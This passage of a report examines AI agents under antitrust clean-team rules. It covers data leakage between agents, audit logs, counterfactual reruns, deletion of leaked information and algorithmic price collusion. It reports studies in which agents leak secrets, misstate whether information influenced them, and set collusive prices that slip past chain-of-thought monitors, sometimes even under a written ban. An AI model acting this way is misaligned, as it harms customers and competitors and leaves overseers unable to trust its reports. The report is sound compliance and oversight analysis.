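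Other tests also found that leaks tend to come early. Park and colleagues report that about 75% of the most serious violations occurred in an agent's first three turns. In the negotiations that Juneja and colleagues studied, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often gave away a substantial part of their secrets by the second or third round, possibly because an agent begins by explaining its situation, when it has the most to reveal. If a lawyer has time to read only part of what A's planning agent sends to B, the opening messages of each conversation are a sensible choice.

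An agent may also leak because others around it have done so. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran 2,533 agents for 25 simulated days on a discussion site similar to Reddit. Each agent had a profile of its owner, with personal details such as health, money and work. When a reply in a thread revealed some of these details, the next reply also did so 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a reply that revealed none.

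Imitation may not explain all of this eightfold difference. A thread in which agents introduce themselves invites personal details from everyone. The leak rate was over 16% in the community for introductions and under 2% in technical ones, so a leaking reply may just be a sign that the thread is about personal matters. Comparing threads on the same topic would help separate the effect of imitation from that of topic.

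The researchers also placed single agents in frozen copies of the site, most of which contained extra posts that made disclosure look normal. An instruction to keep personal information private helped some models much more than others. With it, GPT-5's leaking posts fell from 2,296 to 482, while GPT-4o's fell only from 2,624 to 2,102. Priyanshu and colleagues describe their counts as an upper bound, because the model that judged the posts could only approximate what was appropriate in each setting.

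A could have the same problem in a project channel that several agents share. Once one agent writes "B charges customer 17 $10 for gloves", the message stays in the context of every agent that reads the channel, and those agents may write later messages in the same form. Deleting the first message quickly would keep the leak and the bad example from spreading further.

The newest models in these five tests are GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and preview versions of Gemini 3, all from late 2025. *Loose Lips* dates from 2026 but tests small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A should not treat any of these rates as a forecast for an agent it would deploy now. Later models may well reveal less, just as GPT-5 revealed less than half as much as GPT-4 under the same instructions, but A would need to test its own agents on its own kinds of data to find out.

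### What protection costs in completed work

A company could stop its agents from leaking by not letting them communicate, so a low leak rate means little unless the agents also get their work done. Sharma and colleagues found that models that shared more of the necessary facts also shared more of the inappropriate ones. A small Qwen model shared about 40% of the facts its tasks required and leaked 3.6% of those it should have withheld. The smallest Llama model shared only 26% of the required facts and leaked 0.9% of those it should have withheld.

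Models seem to leak more when they are more willing to share. This narrower claim fits Sharma and colleagues' results better than their own conclusion that more capable models leak more. The largest Qwen model leaked less than the two smallest ones, and it also provided slightly less of the necessary information. When the instructions stressed that the task must succeed, agents shared about 17% more of the necessary facts and leaked 39% more of the inappropriate ones.

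This trade-off is not inevitable. For the two GPT-5.1 agents that Park and colleagues tested, suppose that completing the task and keeping the rules had nothing to do with each other. The pair would then do both in

0.76 × 0.73 ≈ 0.55,

or 55% of scenarios, and the actual figure was 56%. Keeping secrets did not make these agents noticeably less likely to finish a given task. Two Qwen agents completed 42% of tasks and kept the rules in 68% of scenarios. By the same calculation they should have done both about 29% of the time, but they managed only 15%. For them, success in one respect often came with failure in the other. With only 100 scenarios these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a stronger model can find ways to do the work without revealing the secret.

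Pairs in which GPT-5.1 spoke first still completed fewer tasks with privacy rules (71%) than without them (about 82%). In about 35% of the sampled cases, the agents became so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification. The invented details described earlier accounted for 41% of the failed tasks in the sample.

How much protection costs also depends on how A provides it:

| Protection | Leakage, without and with it | Work completed, without and with it |
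|---|---|---|
| Instructions that name the secrets, GPT-4 (Juneja and colleagues) | 61.4%, then 56.0% of secrets | Agreement in 13.5%, then 9.2% of negotiations |
| Instructions that name the secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Juneja and colleagues) | 56.0%, then 50.7% of secrets | Agreement in 7.9%, then 6.6% of negotiations |
| Software filter on internal messages and memory (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 31.5%, then 2.4% internal leakage | 78.6%, then 73.9% of tasks |

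The instructions reduced leakage only slightly. They may not fully explain the lost agreements, since agreement was rare with or without them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached one in either case. Performance on another measure, the number of a task's requirements that the latest proposal met, generally rose with leakage.

The filter did much better. El Yagoubi and colleagues tried it on 120 scenarios, where it masked every restricted field in messages between agents and in anything they wrote to memory. Task success fell by 4.7 percentage points, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. A more selective filter might avoid some of this loss. The language converter and abstraction filter tested on ConVerse reduced leaks without making the plans worse. But the scenarios came with a complete list of restricted fields. A would have to produce such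 a list itself, and much of B's information is in free text.

A filter also protects only the messages it checks. In the tests that compared defences, software that cleaned the final answers cut leaks in them from 48% to 1% of runs. Internal leaks stayed at 31% because the software didn't check internal messages. If A checks only the savings report that reaches its managers, it will miss any leak in a note that the clean agent sends to another agent.

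### Why people and agents are hard to compare

The 68.8% figure for agents and the "not much evidence" finding for institutional investors describe different situations and count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that agents are far worse at keeping secrets.

**Access to the secret.** A fund manager behind a bank's barrier does not have the information unless someone on the other side passes it on. In most of the agent tests, the agent that leaks already has the secret in its context, and only its instructions or its own judgement keep it from sharing it. It is more like a clean team member than someone outside the barrier. The tests therefore mostly measure how discreet a model is, and do not show how well a barrier works when software refuses the pricing agent's request for B's price list.

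**The unit of counting.** El Yagoubi and colleagues count runs, Juneja and colleagues count secrets, and Priyanshu and colleagues count posts. The choice can change the result enormously. A typical AgentLeak scenario has 26 restricted fields. Suppose each of these has a 4.4% chance of appearing in a message, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appears is

1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁶ ≈ 0.69.

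A model that leaks about one restricted field in 23 could still leak something in 69% of runs. Its rate per field would be close to the highest rates in *Loose Lips*. The true rate per field could be much higher, because leaks often occur together, as when an agent forwards an entire record. By the same measure, an employee who worked with 26 confidential facts and mentioned one to a colleague would count as having leaked, but the bank studies have no way of recording that.

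Massa and Rehman could detect a leak only if somebody traded on it, whereas the agent tests also count leaks that nobody acted on. In AgentLeak, the coordinator and the worker usually serve the same organisation. For example, A's orchestrator might send the hospital's full account history to A's delivery agent, which needs only the address. This breaks the rule against sharing more than necessary and gives a hacker one more place to find the data, but no competitor learns anything. If A's clean agent instead sent B's prices to A's pricing agent, the leak could harm every customer the two firms compete for, yet a count of leaked fields gives both messages the same weight.

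The bankers and investors in these studies had money to gain from a leak and good reason to hide it. Most of the agents leaked while trying to be helpful, in messages that the researchers could read. If a company keeps such messages and has a person or program read them, it can find leaks that would leave no trace among people. But an agent may have hundreds of conversations a day in which a secret could slip out, compared with a few for an employee.

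The scenarios with two owners are the closest match for A's planning agent. Two GPT-5.1 agents broke at least one privacy rule in 27% of them. If the planning agent had 20 conversations with B's agents and each carried that risk independently, the chance of no violations would be 0.73²⁰, or about 0.2%. A newer model might cut the risk to 2% per conversation. The chance of no violations would then be about 67% over 20 conversations and less than 2% over 200.

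## Auditing the barrier and responding to a breach

When a barrier does leak, A's lawyers need a way to find out and a plan for what to do next. The FTC staff guidance tells antitrust lawyers to monitor whether people follow the protocol, and to look for sloppy habits as well as clear breaches. If the lawyers discover a problem during the waiting period, they should:

- stop the exchange immediately, since FTC staff would insist on it anyway
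- find out how much information changed hands, and whether and how anyone used it
- consider telling FTC staff before the staff find the documents themselves.

When the bidding ends, everyone who received confidential data must destroy it as their agreements require. The guidance recommends extending this requirement to any internal analysis based on the data, stating the penalties for a breach, and checking afterwards that people complied.

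In the earlier leak, A's pricing agent found the clean agent's note about B's $10 glove price and bid $9.95 to the hospital. Suppose the agent read the note at 9:04 on Monday, and someone checking the logs discovers this on Thursday. A's lawyer should pause the pricing agent, have someone who hasn't seen the note set prices, and block access to the folder. She should not delete anything yet, because she still has to find out what the agent did with the price. Outside counsel can hold a sealed copy of the evidence in the meantime.

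### The record a court would want

Law firms have long had to prove that their barriers work. According to Pereyra, if a former client asks a court to disqualify a firm, the court will want to know who the firm screened, when the screen began, what measures it included and whether they worked.

The American Bar Association's model rule makes firms create part of this record in advance. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule* (2023), the notice to the former client must describe the screening procedures, state that the firm and the screened lawyer are complying, mention that a tribunal may be able to review the matter, and promise a prompt answer to questions and objections. The screened lawyer and a partner must certify compliance at reasonable intervals if the former client asks in writing, and again when the screen ends. Downey Law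 Group traces the certificates to a 2009 amendment and thinks the drafters probably meant it to make firms apply screens as rigorously as possible.

A person at A would have to certify on an agent's behalf, as with a clean team undertaking, and would need evidence to rely on. Pereyra argues that firms should log every document an agent retrieves, every context and every session, in enough detail to prove that no restricted information got through. He cites no court decision on such logs, so it is uncertain how much weight a judge would give them.

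### What agent logs can show

An ordinary record of tool calls would show that A's pricing agent searched a folder and later sent a bid. It might not show that the agent saved a lesson from the note, or that a summary carried B's price into the next day's work. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a record for every point at which information moves, including when an agent reads a document, loads a memory, summarises old text, writes to memory, acts, or passes work to a subagent. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where the information came from and who authorised the step.

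The software around the model writes the records, because the model may misreport what it read. The records go into a store that the agent can't change. Each record contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so anyone who checks the chain can see if somebody has altered or removed an entry.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with planted faults. Tool-call logs alone caught 16.7% of the faults. The full records caught 98.3% with no false alarms, and identified the step at fault just as often. Without the links between each item and its sources, the records identified the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. The same researchers designed both the faults and the records, so real breaches may be harder to trace, but the links to sources are worth keeping.

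The records take up little space, at an average of about 524 bytes each, but reading them takes a lot of time. If A's agents make 200 runs a day with 1,000 records each, a person who spends ten seconds on every record would need about 556 hours to review one day's records.

Software therefore has to do most of the reading. It can check every record for one simple fault, such as anything derived from B's price list reaching a recipient who isn't on the permitted list. Idowu and colleagues suggest combining random audits with audits triggered by alerts from such checks. Random audits are better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. A lawyer who spends about five and a half hours a day reading a random 1% of the records has only a 1% chance of seeing any particular leak. But if an agent repeats the same mistake 300 times that day, the lawyer has about a 95% chance of seeing it at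 least once.

The logs may also contain the secrets they are meant to protect. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full text in a restricted or encrypted store and using keyed hashes for identifiers elsewhere. If prices were hashed without a key, anybody could hash every price from one cent to $20 and see which result matched the record.

### Rerunning the agent without the information

Nobody can send a sales manager back to Monday morning to see what she would have bid without knowing B's price. With an agent, A can come close, provided it saved the agent's earlier state:

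1. Use the log to find the moment just before the agent read the note.
2. Restore the agent's context, memory and files from that moment, and disconnect its tools from real customers.
3. Run the agent several times with the note and several times without it, and keep everything else the same.
4. Compare the bids.

Researchers already use this method for other purposes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results and replays the run from that point to see what the document contributed. *AGORA* (2026) tests whether an earlier step still matters by asking an agent for its next action eight times, four with that step in the context and four without.

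The repetition is necessary because the same agent can behave differently each time it runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. When they repeated a test without changing anything, the share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The variation remained at temperature 0, which should in theory remove randomness. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the task. If A compared Monday's real bid with a single rerun, it couldn't tell whether the note or chance had caused any difference.

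*Example – Twenty bids for the hospital*

| Version | Bids per case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | $9.95, $9.95, $9.90, $9.95, $9.95, $9.85, $9.95, $9.95, $9.90, $9.95 | $9.93 |
| Without the note | $9.00, $9.10, $8.95, $9.00, $9.20, $9.00, $8.90, $9.05, $9.00, $9.10 | $9.03 |

Every bid with the note is higher than every bid without it. If the note made no difference, the chance of the ten highest bids all falling in the first row would be 1 in 184,756. A's lawyer can conclude that the agent used B's price and that this raised its bids by about 90 cents a case. That is a much more precise answer than she could get by interviewing an employee.

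Removing the note also shortens the context, which could affect the bids slightly. A better comparison replaces the note with a harmless one of similar length. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a matching agent a neutral message in place of the secret.

Asking the agent whether it used the note is a poor substitute for rerunning the agent without it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine of the models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1-31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Extra training made four smaller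 models much more accurate at reporting whether a suggestion had influenced them, so asking the agent may become more useful.

### Why finding no difference proves little

If the two sets of bids had come out almost the same, the result could have had several explanations, so A could not have offered it to the FTC as proof that its agent never used B's price.

The effect may be too small to detect. If bids normally vary by about 10 cents, ten runs of each kind will detect a 13-cent difference about four times in five. Detecting a 5-cent difference equally often takes about 63 runs of each kind, and detecting a one-cent difference takes about 1,570. Even so, a difference of 5 cents a case adds up to $5,000 over 100,000 cases.

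The agent may also have had the information from another source. If a manager had typed B's price into the agent's instructions, removing the note would change nothing, because the instructions would still contain the price. A note can also reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway, which Zhou and colleagues count as no influence. And the test covers only the decisions that A reruns, so it could miss a later use of the note. A's agent might have bid $9.95 without the note, but saved B's price and used it the following month.

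Replays become less reliable as they continue. The hospital asked for a lower price on Tuesday, but it might have accepted at once if the agent had bid $9 on Monday. A can rerun Monday's decision fairly well, but not the negotiation after it, because there is no record of how the hospital would have responded to a $9 bid.

Traces of the note may remain even in the "clean" version. To save time, the computers that run a model often keep a KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tested seven models after an agent had undone a step and removed the text from its request. The old cache still changed 25 of 63 decisions, though three of the models were unaffected. Rebuilding the cache fixed the problem in every case, so A should start each rerun with a fresh one.

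A clear difference is therefore strong evidence that the agent used the information, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that it didn't. Even a convincing negative result would not undo the disclosure, and the FTC can challenge the disclosure alone, as it did in the hair transplant case.

### Removing information from context and memory

Once the lawyers have their evidence, A can begin destroying the leaked information. A can easily clear the pricing agent's context by ending the session, deleting its text and cache, and starting a new agent. But the hospital already has the $9.95 bid, so A's lawyers have to decide whether to withdraw it and let someone who never saw the note prepare a new one.

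Stored notes are harder to clean up. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents a piece of information, let them write answers, summaries or plans based on it, and then tried several ways of making them forget it. After the original memory record was deleted, the agents still leaked the information in 86-100% of runs, exactly as often as with no deletion. When told to forget it, they still revealed it in response to at least one of six test questions every time.

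Searching the agents' output for the secret would have missed some of the damage. In one test, agents learned that their user wanted to avoid one of two similar providers, and the user later withdrew that preference. Even after the record was deleted, the agents chose the other provider every time without mentioning the reason, while agents that had never known the preference chose it 32% of the time. Similarly, A's pricing agent could keep bidding just under $10 without writing down B's price.

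A therefore has to trace what the agent wrote after reading the note. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include every later message derived from the deleted content, much as the FTC wants companies to destroy analysis along with data. In tests by Saleh and colleagues, a single question recovered a deleted secret from an agent's summary in about two-thirds of cases. When the software used its records to find and rebuild every summary based on the deleted message, the questions recovered nothing. But those records were complete and the summaries only joined the original messages together, while an agent's real notes are usually less tidy.

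*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) deals with this by assuming, as information-flow control does, that everything in the context influenced whatever the agent writes next. Its system, Linera, encrypts each note with a key that depends on the keys of all the note's sources. Destroying one source's key makes every note derived from that source unreadable, including undiscovered copies in backups. In a test with 71 secrets, someone who obtained all the files and current keys could recover 70 after ordinary deletion and none after Linera's.

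The drawback is that Linera also destroys innocent notes. If an agent has to forget a share *p* of its messages, chosen at random, a note based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

When *p* is 1%, a note based on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving, and a note based on 100 messages has about a 37% chance. The measured losses were similar. Forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. A's clean agent should therefore write many short notes with few sources each, instead of one long summary.

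Deleting the note and everything derived from it may still not be enough, because separate records can reveal the same fact. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long simulated conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied them. After the message stating a secret was deleted, a model could still work it out from the remaining evidence in 85-99% of cases. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a model reduced this to 39-76%. Similarly, A could delete B's glove price but still hold the shipping volume and revenue needed to calculate it.

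Instead of editing the agent's memory, A can go back to the saved state from before the exposure and replay the later work without the note. Yao and colleagues found no leaks after doing this, and the agents behaved like ones that had never seen the information. If a session has *T* steps and the information arrived at step *τ*, the replay takes

*T* − *τ* + 1

steps. For a note that arrived at step 900 of 1,000, A would replay 101 steps. An early leak that nobody notices for weeks is much more expensive, which is a good reason to check the logs often. A replay also can't undo messages already sent, or remove the same information where it came from another source.

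If the whole deal fails, A no longer needs any of B's data, so it can delete the clean agent's separate store and then look for copies elsewhere.

### Removing information from a model's weights

The hardest case is when A has trained its model on the pricing agent's records. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and no single weight contains B's glove price. Retraining a large model from scratch without the data is often too expensive, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026).

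Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, change an existing model to stop it from producing certain information, but they are not yet dependable enough to support a promise to B. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* finds that a model can often infer a removed fact from related facts it retains. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that standard tests may overstate how much a model has forgotten, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that studies keep finding leaks of information that models had supposedly unlearned.

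If A only gave a general model some extra training, it has the easier option of discarding the trained version and returning to the one from before B's data went in. This works only if A kept the earlier version and knows which data went into each round of training. It is safer to keep clean-team material and the pricing agent's logs out of training until the deal closes.

### What makes people and agents comply

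The threat of dismissal helps keep employees to these rules. A lawyer who ignores a screen may also face professional discipline, and the firm risks losing the case and being sued for malpractice. Idowu and colleagues give examples of penalties for cartels, in which competitors secretly coordinate. After two Australian waste companies fixed prices, a court fined them AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million and banned their former chief executives from managing companies for five years.

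Authorities also run leniency programmes, under which the first member to report a cartel can escape punishment. Each member therefore has to worry that another will report first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

Idowu and colleagues look for a counterpart to each of these pressures among AI agents, and describe the difficulties:

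| Pressure on people and firms | Counterpart for agents | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | A lower reward or score after a violation | It may be impossible to tell which agent, component or part of the training was responsible |
| Dismissal or exclusion from a market | Loss of tools, memory or contact with other agents, or a ban from the platform | An owner can copy, reset or slightly change the agent and start again |
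| Leniency for the first to confess | No penalty for the first agent to report a violation and hand over its logs | Agents may file false reports, and may not recognise a violation |

Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing agents learned by trial and error. A penalty for charging more than the market average sharply reduced coordination, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it. This is evidence about agents that are still learning from rewards. A's pricing agent starts each job with a fresh context, so a penalty after one job won't affect its behavior in the next unless A changes its training, instructions or memory. Removing its access to the shared folder would repair the barrier and prevent a repeat of the leak, but it wouldn't act as a deterrent. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is mostly conceptual and that they haven't tested the full set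 of measures.

The objection about copying is serious if the law or platform punishes the agent itself, because a developer whose "Model A" is banned could release "Model A.1" the next day. False reports are easier to manage where good logs exist. If a reporting agent has to identify the record that shows the violation, a lawyer can check that record, and the agent doesn't need to understand that anyone did anything wrong.

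Holding the agent's owner liable removes much of the difficulty. A remains the same company however often it resets its pricing agent, and it has money to pay a fine. A court can establish that A's agent read B's price and used it without knowing which weights produced the $9.95 bid. The penalty gives A's managers a reason to build the barrier properly, which is where they can make the most difference.

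The penalty has to be large enough to make leaking unprofitable on average. If the hospital buys 20,000 cases, A earns $18,000 from charging an extra 90 cents on each. If A expects authorities to discover only one such leak in ten, a fine below $180,000 could leave leaking profitable on average.

It may also be unclear which company should pay. Idowu and colleagues list the developer of the underlying model, the firm that adapted and deployed the agent, and the operator of the platform where agents interact. Logs can help, but Shah and Kathrotia caution that finding the technical cause of a failure is different from deciding who is legally responsible. In the glove case, A ran both agents and the shared folder, so it is the natural party to hold liable. If A had labelled the note correctly and the provider's software had ignored the label, the provider should bear some of the cost. A, B and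 the provider can agree on much of this in advance in their contracts, but those contracts don't limit what an antitrust agency may do.

Leniency is harder to apply to an accidental leak, even when the owner is liable. Cartel members confess because they fear another member will confess first. When one of A's agents opens the wrong note, B may never find out, and the FTC guidance promises no immunity to companies that come forward. The pressure on A to disclose a leak has to come from elsewhere, such as from staff who can read the logs and report what they find. Idowu and colleagues note that a 2019 EU directive requires safe channels for such reports and protects from retaliation the people who use them. A could also give an outside auditor access to the logs, and the auditor would have less to lose than staff by reporting the leak.

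## Coordination that needs no exchange of information

A and B could both end up charging high prices even if the barrier between them works perfectly. Suppose B's price list never reaches A's pricing agent, nobody at A approves B's discounts, and the firms can prove both from their logs. Each firm's agent can still follow the other's published prices and conclude that a price cut would only lead the other firm to cut its prices too. This is tacit coordination, and a barrier can't stop it because there is no message to block.

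US law mostly allows competitors to coordinate tacitly, without exchanging information, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) argues that the law can tolerate this only because people find tacit coordination difficult. Researchers have been testing whether it is also difficult for AI agents.

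### A small pricing game

Suppose A and B sell bandages to small clinics at prices they publish online every Monday. A box costs either firm $7, and the clinics buy 2,000 boxes a week. If both firms charge the same price, they split the sales. If one is cheaper, it gets them all. To keep things simple, each firm can charge only $10 or $9. Their weekly profits are:

| | B charges $10 | B charges $9 |
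|---|---|---|
| **A charges $10** | A $3,000, B $3,000 | A $0, B $4,000 |
| **A charges $9** | A $4,000, B $0 | A $2,000, B $2,000 |

If the firms played only once, both would charge $9, because that earns more whatever the other firm does. But they meet again every Monday. Suppose each follows the rule "charge $10 as long as the other firm does, and $9 forever after if it doesn't". A firm that cuts its price gains $1,000 this week and loses $1,000 in every later week. If *δ* is what a dollar next week is worth today, keeping the price at $10 pays when

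*δ* ≥ (4,000 − 3,000) / (4,000 − 2,000) = 0.5.

Almost any firm values a dollar next week at more than 50 cents today, so both firms can keep charging $10 without communicating. With five firms sharing the same sales, the threshold rises to 87.5 cents, because each firm earns less from the high price and has more to gain by undercutting the others.

Two firms that always charge the low price of $9 also have no reason to change, so high prices aren't inevitable. Real firms have many prices to choose from, and without talking they may never settle on the same high one.

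### From learning algorithms to language models

Most experiments use a version of this game in which firms can choose any price and a cheaper firm wins only some of its rival's customers. Each unit costs $1. Two competing firms would charge about $1.47, and two firms that maximised their joint profit would charge about $1.93. Researchers often report the profit gain,

Δ = (*P* − *C*) / (*M* − *C*),

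where *P* is the firms' average profit, *C* is their profit under competition, and *M* is their profit if they act as a monopoly. A gain of 0 means competition, and 1 means the firms do as well as a perfect cartel.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each firm a Q-learning algorithm. The algorithm tries out prices and scores how profitable each one is, given the prices of the previous round. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

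These algorithms learn slowly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) treated learning as complete only after the algorithms' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. No distributor could run that many practice rounds on real customers.

Language models don't need to exchange information to coordinate on prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told agents running on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit and let them keep short notes between rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody mentioned coordination to them, but they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Worry about starting a price war was one of the causes of the high prices. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

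### A written ban and enforced rules

An obvious response is to tell the agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI* using a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each of the two firms could make two products and had a cost advantage in one of them. They could collude by dividing the market, with each making mainly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

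The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, ordinary software monitored market shares and output, and responded to suspicious patterns with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms that changed their behavior could regain good standing.

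| Condition | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference, while enforcement greatly reduced market division. However, the enforcement software checked for much the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, and it sent the agents notices with instructions to diversify. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that drop, so it is unclear how much customers gained.

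Other experiments show that a written ban on collusion can raise prices or push them almost down to cost. Riemer and colleagues had two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for 300 rounds, starting near the competitive level. With an instruction to maximise profit, the average price rose to $1.67. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised it further, to $1.90, although profits fell. The agents had become worse at pricing, which hurt both the firms and their customers. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction almost perfectly.

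| Model | Price above the competitive level, without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model (Riemer and colleagues) | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 (Riemer and colleagues) | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini (Keppo and colleagues) | 57% | 29% below |

The ban led GPT-5 mini to charge about $1.04 for something that cost $1 to make, a margin no business would accept for long. But in the Cournot market, the ban raised the same model's average collusion score from 2.93 to 3.60. A should include a ban in its pricing agent's instructions, since adding one costs nothing, but A can't know the ban's effect until it has tested its agent's model in its own market.

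Enforcement also has to be strong enough. Riemer and colleagues added a second model that could fine the firms, and prices barely changed. They had told this model to keep fines as low as possible, and it fined the firms about 4% of their profits. Without fines, nearly 19% of the firms' profit came from pricing above the competitive level, so collusion still paid. The fines in the Cournot market were much larger.

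### Reading an agent's reasoning

A's lawyers might not find signs of collusion in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Riemer and colleagues adjusted the DeepSeek model's internal calculations to make it price more or less competitively, and the profit gain went from 0.01 at one extreme to 0.78 at the other. A second model read the reasoning and put the chance of collusion at 32-34% throughout. None of the seven models that judged the reasoning tracked the change in behaviour.

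That experiment altered the model, but unaltered models show a similar gap. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models in markets with two or three firms. The model whose stated reasoning best matched how it made decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. They conclude that monitoring the reasoning can't be the only safeguard.

The rerun test from the previous section doesn't solve the problem either. If A reruns its pricing agent without B's published prices, the bids will probably change, but that proves only that the agent used public information, which the law allows. Models might also learn to signal to each other covertly, and a barrier designed to catch restricted facts could miss those signals.

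### Copies of one model

A clean team works partly because its members are not the people who set prices. Separating two copies of one model gives less assurance, because both may reason the same way from the same facts.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four models from different companies into markets with four firms, where the competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. Each firm chose its opening price before seeing any other firm's. Firms using Gemini opened at $3.00 in all 220 cases, and firms using Claude opened at $2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Two human sales managers would hardly pick the same opening price every time, even if they had read the same textbooks. The effect depends on the model, since the opening prices of GPT and DeepSeek varied widely.

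*Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses mathematically how two sellers that use the same model could end up colluding, partly because of the model's bias towards recommending high prices. If A's and B's agents share such a bias, each could raise its price without any information about the other.

Using different models seems the natural remedy, but it doesn't work reliably. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds:

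| Models used by the four firms | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| All GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

Across all combinations, mixed markets had a somewhat lower profit gain than markets with a single model, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini tended to keep prices high whichever models it competed against, because it started high and stopped adjusting early. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

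GPT's figure is negative because its firms charged an average of $2.62, so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers and earned less than they would have under competition. Only 0.5% of GPT's notes contained words such as "cooperate" or "coordinate", compared with 53% of Gemini's, so anyone searching the notes for signs of collusion would have missed the market with the highest prices.

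### Rivals that use the same vendor

If A and B rent their pricing agents from the same software company, that company may link them. Antitrust lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and its contracts with A and B as the spokes. In the United States, the spokes alone don't make a conspiracy between A and B. There must also be a rim, meaning an agreement between the two.

Courts can infer an agreement among competitors from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. The distributors went along. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it, even if they had never spoken to each other.

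People disagree about how this test applies when the hub is a pricing tool. In March 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC supported tenants suing the software company Yardi and several landlords. The agencies argued that competitors can break the law by jointly relying on an algorithm, even if they never talk to each other and sometimes depart from its recommendations. That December, a federal court in Seattle let the case go ahead, reasoning that landlords might have accepted an invitation to act together by giving Yardi sensitive data in return for its pricing advice.

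In August 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels didn't restrain trade merely because each of them licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued hadn't alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. They had also stopped arguing that the hotels conspired with each other, so the court didn't decide that question.

The cases are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. If a vendor pools A's and B's confidential data, as RealPage did with landlords' data, the firms face a serious risk of antitrust liability. They also risk liability if the vendor tells both of them that prices will rise once enough distributors sign up, because each then knows what the other is joining. If A and B independently license the same general-purpose model and it receives only public prices, *Gibson* suggests that the licences alone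 are lawful.

Two copies of one model might also arrive at the same high price under that last arrangement. The law here may be shifting in plaintiffs' favor. Riemer and colleagues point to a 2025 California law that helps people who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

### Whether simulated markets overstate the risk

Simulated markets are simpler than real ones. They have a few similar firms, no new competitors, and customers who behave predictably. Keppo and colleagues tested how much this matters, using agents based on a DeepSeek reasoning model:

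| Market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| One agent cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One agent uses a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents | 36% |
| Four agents | 11% |
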